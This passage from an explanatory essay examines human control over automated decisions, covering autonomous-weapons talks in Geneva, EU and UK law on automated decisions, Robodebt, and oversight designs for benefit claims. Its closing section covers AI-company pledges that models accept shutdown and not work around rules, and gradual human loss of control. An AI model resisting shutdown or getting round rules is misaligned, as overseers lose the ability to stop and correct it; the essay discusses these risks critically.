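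Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a private company could set a stricter limit. The US military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, but the company's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company labelled a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

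Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons resembled Dennett's view more than Asaro's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that take people out of the decision entirely, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. This objection weakens as models become more reliable. It also concerns only the last step of the kill chain, so a company could forbid its model to fire a weapon and still let it rank targets for an officer to approve, the use that worries Davidovic.

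### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, and one banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. The ICRC wants a new protocol to do the same for the worst autonomous weapons. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

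In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore agree on what a document might contain without agreeing that it would be legally binding. In their draft of December 2025, they wrote that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was necessary for autonomous weapons to comply with international law.

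The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made, but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the member states had to decide whether to begin those negotiations. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, and delegates had to continue informally.

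In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal was then weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

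The conference therefore ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that member states will then decide whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Stanciuc says it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.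 ABC News points out that both countries are developing such weapons and would like fewer restrictions.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. They argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to a Brazilian diplomat whom Stanciuc cites, some of the treaty's supporters softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

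Both sides accept that existing law applies to these weapons, but they disagree about whether general rules are enough. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, for example, but doesn't specify how many hours a drone may hunt without supervision, and two armies acting in good faith could reach very different answers. A treaty could set a limit. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will now have to pursue one outside the convention, where Russia couldn't veto it. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines was negotiated that way. It led most countries to give up the mines, but Russia, China and the United States never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours announced in 2025 that they were leaving.

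### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and includes no means of checking whether either country complies.

The argument for machines is unusually weak for nuclear launch decisions. Arkin can imagine testing a robot against the record of thousands of soldiers, but there is no record of correct and incorrect nuclear launches on which to train or test a machine. Launch decisions are also so rare that automating them would save hardly any work. Some strategists see one advantage in an automatic system, because it could retaliate even if a first strike killed the country's leaders, but a false alarm could also cause it to start a war.

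On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system, so he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

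Petrov's job was to interpret the warning before it reached the people who could launch missiles. Davidovic expects armies to give this sort of work to AI agents. The promise made in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that would warn a president of incoming missiles.

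## Which decisions should stay with people, and what does the law require?

Governments haven't agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons, but European laws already restrict the use of machines to refuse people loans, jobs and benefits. Most of these laws regulate how an organisation reaches a decision rather than whether the decision is right.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers a refused loan but not a film recommendation. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract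 or on consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Courts have made it harder to use two apparent ways around the word "solely". A bank could let a machine decide and have an officer click "refuse", or it could buy a score from another company and say that the score was only advice.

The case about credit scores began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how scoring worked, but kept the weightings secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first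 ruling on Article 22 GDPR* stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the score's weight in practice, since a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court's other reason was that people would otherwise lose protection. Anyone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender had counted as making the decision, it would have had to explain a score whose weights it didn't know, while the agency that knew them would have had no duty to explain.

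The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes, applies without anyone having to invoke it. A bank therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it automates these decisions. The ruling leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". A lender whose officers approve a third of low-scoring applicants may well fall outside the ruling, but its officers are probably exercising some judgement.

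Four Uber drivers brought the case about clicking in Amsterdam, where the company has its European base. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that for three of the four, Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber hadn't heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. This is a useful test of a human reviewer, and the hurried loan officer with 200 files would probably fail it.

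### What the EU is changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act. One of the GDPR amendments, which are not yet law, would change the contract exception. At present, a court deciding whether automation was necessary can consider that a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, the existence of a human alternative would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concluded this change would have strengthened Uber's position.

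EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the Commission's proposal could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit and reduce human intervention to a formality. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers the proposal the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. That view has some merit, because a human could in theory make almost any decision, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would cover almost nothing. But how "necessary" is read matters most in cases like the drivers', where a company wants to end someone's livelihood without hearing their side.

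The member states' governments, acting through the Council, were more cautious than the Commission. Barczentewicz reports that their May 2026 draft kept the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about human alternatives into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but doesn't bind like an article. In a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), that recital adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

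The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) suggests that the Parliament's committees want to keep most of the safeguards on automated decisions. In December 2026, the old Article 22 still applies.

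### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. It imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which include judging whether people qualify for credit or essential public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

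Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest to this for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In a benefits office, an official who watches the system and can step in may be enough. The organisation must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but they may still miss most errors, as many reviewers do in experiments.

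These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the AI half of the Omnibus, which became law in July, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the postponement the law's most significant change. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. A benefits office that installs a high-risk system today must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, but not yet with Article 14 of the AI Act.

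### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone without having to meet one of three exceptions, as they did before. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so a disability claim still gets more protection than a loan application.

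The plumber with the broken wrist lives in Lyon, where her bank must show that it needs to automate the decision before it can refuse her automatically. In Leeds, the bank wouldn't have to show this, so most of her protection would depend on her deciding to complain. In either city, she could ask for a person to review the refusal.

The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a person clicking "approve" as a formality shouldn't count. The Act also lets ministers make regulations about which kinds of involvement are meaningful. Those regulations could make the law clearer, but they could also let a government approve its own arrangements.

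### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. Its central calculation was a division, and the scheme used no AI and did not resemble a person.

Australian benefits depended on what a claimant earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the whole year. The scheme spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the claimant had reported. If the two didn't match and the claimant didn't supply evidence such as old payslips, the scheme treated the average as actual income and calculated a debt.

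Suppose a woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each. Then she loses her job, and for the other 13 she earns nothing and receives a fortnightly benefit of A$550. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

- Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000.
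- The average is 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
- At that income her benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.
- Over 13 fortnights, the scheme finds a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850.

Averaging gives the right answer when a person's earnings stay the same. The government applied it to people who claimed unemployment benefit for part of the year, and it worked worst for them because their earnings changed.

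In 2021 the judge who approved a settlement with the victims found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts calculated this way, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no change in the law was necessary. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

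### Would a person have stopped it?

The arithmetic behind the A$5,850 debt was correct, so an official who checked only the arithmetic would have approved it. The rule was wrong, and so was the decision to make claimants disprove their debts. Many no longer had payslips from several years earlier. Some officials saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, warned her managers in 2017 that it was producing false debts, but she had no power to stop it.

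Requiring an official to investigate each case before the government claimed a debt would have helped a great deal. Before Robodebt, staff investigated suspicious cases and could demand records from employers. An official who had to find out what the woman earned each fortnight would have discovered that she owed nothing. The requirement would also have made it impossible to accuse so many people so quickly, because investigations were slow. The government had carried out about 20,000 of them a year, and under Robodebt it sent about 20,000 automated notices a week.

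So Robodebt is better evidence that somebody has to establish the facts before the state takes money from anyone than that a human must approve every decision. It supports mandatory human approval less than people often suppose. Software could establish some of the facts, for example by requesting fortnightly payroll records, and a tired official with a quota could fail to establish them.

### One claim under five arrangements

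Proposals for dividing decisions between people and machines differ mainly in when a person must act. A single disability claim can illustrate how each would work.

Suppose a warehouse worker has multiple sclerosis, and her symptoms come and go. The rule gives support to people who can't walk 50 metres on most days. She had her medical examination on a good day and walked 200 metres. The form records the distance but not how often she can walk it. Her neurologist would confirm that she can't cross the street on four days out of seven, but nobody has asked him. The software therefore classes her as ineligible, even though she qualifies.

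**A person decides every serious case.** If the official has time, he reads about her illness, wonders whether the examination was typical and rings the neurologist, but with 40 files to finish he copies the distance from the form and refuses her. This rule is the simplest to state, and some of its supporters would apply it even to people who would prefer the machine. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) proposes red lines that would rule out some high-stakes automation even where people have nominally consented, because people who depend on a service can't realistically negotiate its terms. That is a fair criticism of the consent exception in Article 22. But careful human decisions take time, and a sick woman could lose her home while waiting six months for one.

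**Human control rises with the stakes and with how hard the decision is to reverse.** Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, set out three levels. Machines can handle routine tasks such as data entry alone, they can propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and they should only assist in high-risk work such as surgery. It is hard to decide which level suits the warehouse worker's claim. The office can reverse a refusal and pay the arrears, which suggests the middle level. But if she has no savings, she may be evicted in the meantime, and the arrears won't get her flat back. A refusal harms some claimants far more than others, so an office that sorts cases by type will put some at the wrong level.

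**The machine may approve or queue a claim but never refuse one.** *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a similar rule to humanitarian aid, where the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The office pays the clear cases at once, and the warehouse worker's file goes to an official. The official has far fewer files than before, so he is more likely to call the neurologist. But he also knows that the machine did not approve the file, and he may treat that as a recommendation to refuse. The office could counteract this by adding some claims to his queue that the machine would have approved.

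**The machine decides and people hear appeals.** She gets a refusal the next morning. If she appeals with a letter from her neurologist, she will probably win. But she has to understand the refusal, know that she can challenge it and have the energy to appeal. Appeals also tend to correct single cases without changing the rule. In 2017 an Australian tribunal began deciding that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against those decisions, so no higher court had to rule on the method, and Robodebt continued for more than two years.

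**People set the goals and audit the results.** Auditors sample refusals, gather full medical evidence and find that the software often wrongly refuses people whose illnesses fluctuate. The office adds a question about bad days to the form. This change helps hundreds of future claimants, but it helps the warehouse worker only if the office also reopens old refusals. Of the five arrangements, this is the only one that makes somebody responsible for looking for patterns.

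### How many people each one fails

In the earlier example of a benefits office, officials would get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and a machine would get 50 wrong. Suppose 600 of the claimants qualify. The machine refuses 30 of them and pays 20 people who don't qualify, while officials would refuse 60 who qualify and pay 40 who don't. Suppose also that officials who review the machine's refusals reverse half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, and that a third of the people wrongly refused would appeal, as would a tenth of those rightly refused.

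| | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people paid | Claims a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Machine decides everything | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Machine decides, officials hear appeals | 25 | 24 | 48 |
| Machine never refuses | 15 | 58 | 410 |

Forbidding the machine to refuse claims leads to more mistakes in total than letting it decide everything (73 instead of 50), but it halves the number of disabled people who wrongly get nothing. It prevents 15 wrong refusals and adds 38 wrong payments, so it is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. For a disability benefit, that seems easy to accept. Appeals help few people in this example mainly because few people appeal, and even a tribunal that never made a mistake would leave 20 qualified people without support.

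These numbers are invented, and a better machine would change them. If it wrongly refused only 3 people, officials reviewing its roughly 400 refusals would fix one or two errors and make about 40 new ones. The office might then do better to have the machine ask more questions before proposing a refusal, and keep its officials for the doubtful cases.

The rule against refusals also works only where one outcome is clearly safe to automate. Paying a claim is usually safe, because a mistake costs only public money. When a court decides whether to take a child from her parents, neither outcome is safe to automate, because either could do terrible harm.

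Humanitarian aid is difficult in another way, because the budget is fixed. Nowak's automated planner ranks households, and if there is enough money for 400 families, the family ranked 900th gets nothing, even though the planner never rejected it. An official can move that family up the list only by moving another one down. Nowak argues that aid agencies now have no manual alternative on this scale, since aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025. Nowak also argues that existing methods already miss many people. In Togo, a system that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households excluded 53% of those who qualified. Nowak's model has passed its tests only on an invented population, so nobody knows whether it would miss fewer people.

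The best arrangement for the warehouse worker is probably one in which the machine approves clear claims, an official with enough time and the power to gather evidence decides whether to refuse the others, and auditors check both. She should also keep her right to appeal, because the official might still get it wrong.

### What it takes to contest a decision

The right to contest an automated decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a page of formulas wouldn't be enough. From an adequate letter, the warehouse worker would learn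 that her result depended on the 200 metres she walked at the examination, and she would know at once what was wrong.

People who want to contest an automated decision often need evidence held by the organisation that made it. Six Uber drivers used the GDPR's right of access to get data about how the company's systems matched, priced and rated their work, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely supported such claims in 2023. Turki reports that the Digital Omnibus could let a company refuse a request by arguing that the worker wants the data for an employment dispute rather than for data protection. Drivers would still have the right to contest automated decisions, but they might not be able to get the information they need to do so.

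*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes the broader criticism that studies of human oversight mostly examine whether the judge, doctor or caseworker is using the machine well, and less often whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Even the right to contest a decision usually doesn't extend to its goal. The warehouse worker can dispute how far she walks, but not whether walking distance is a sensible measure of disability. A parliament or an auditor can reconsider that measure, which is a reason to keep people in charge of the goals however individual claims are decided.

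### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Since people can be present without controlling anything, campaigners and philosophers have tried to define what real control requires. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

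The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so that its behaviour changes if those facts or reasons change. The tracing condition requires that, for any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

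Both conditions come from a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, as Liu and Xu explain, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. A man who shouts at his neighbour out of anger is normally responsible, because he would have stopped if he had seen a child asleep nearby. He isn't responsible if somebody has secretly implanted a device that makes him shout. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a person's own mind to a machine that other people have built.

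The software's handling of the warehouse worker's claim fails the tracking condition, because it would give the same answer whether she could walk 200 metres every day or once a week, and the rule depends on that difference. An official who signs the refusal without asking her how often she can walk that far doesn't fix this. The conditions can also be met without a person deciding her claim. People would control the software in this sense if it collected and used information about her bad days, and if a director understood its limits and answered for its mistakes.

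Robodebt raises the question of whose reasons count. The scheme responded very well to one human purpose, saving money, but not to the purpose of the benefit law, which was to support people according to what they earned in each fortnight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that they mean *moral* reasons, but people who disagree about welfare will disagree about which reasons those are. Liu and Xu concede that the concept has no universally accepted definition and is hard to turn into law. A regulator could still test for tracking by changing one fact that ought to matter in a set of sample claims and checking whether the result changes.

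### What AI companies promise

AI companies now often discuss human control, but they usually mean control over the AI system itself. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company hasn't yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

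OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, saying they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control. Under their plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

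Such promises could prevent some serious harms, but they hardly affect who decides a benefits claim. A model that accepts every instruction to shut down can still refuse 1,000 claims before anyone tells it to stop. Microsoft's rule about failing a task would help in one situation. If an agent lacked a medical report, it would have to leave the claim open instead of guessing. The rule wouldn't have helped against Robodebt, because that system followed its own rule exactly.

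The promises are also voluntary, and OpenAI's doesn't define what would count as surrendering control. If people lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, no laboratory will face a choice about whether to surrender it. Thousands of offices and firms will each have handed over some decisions to models they can no longer work without, even though the models' makers can still switch them off at any time.
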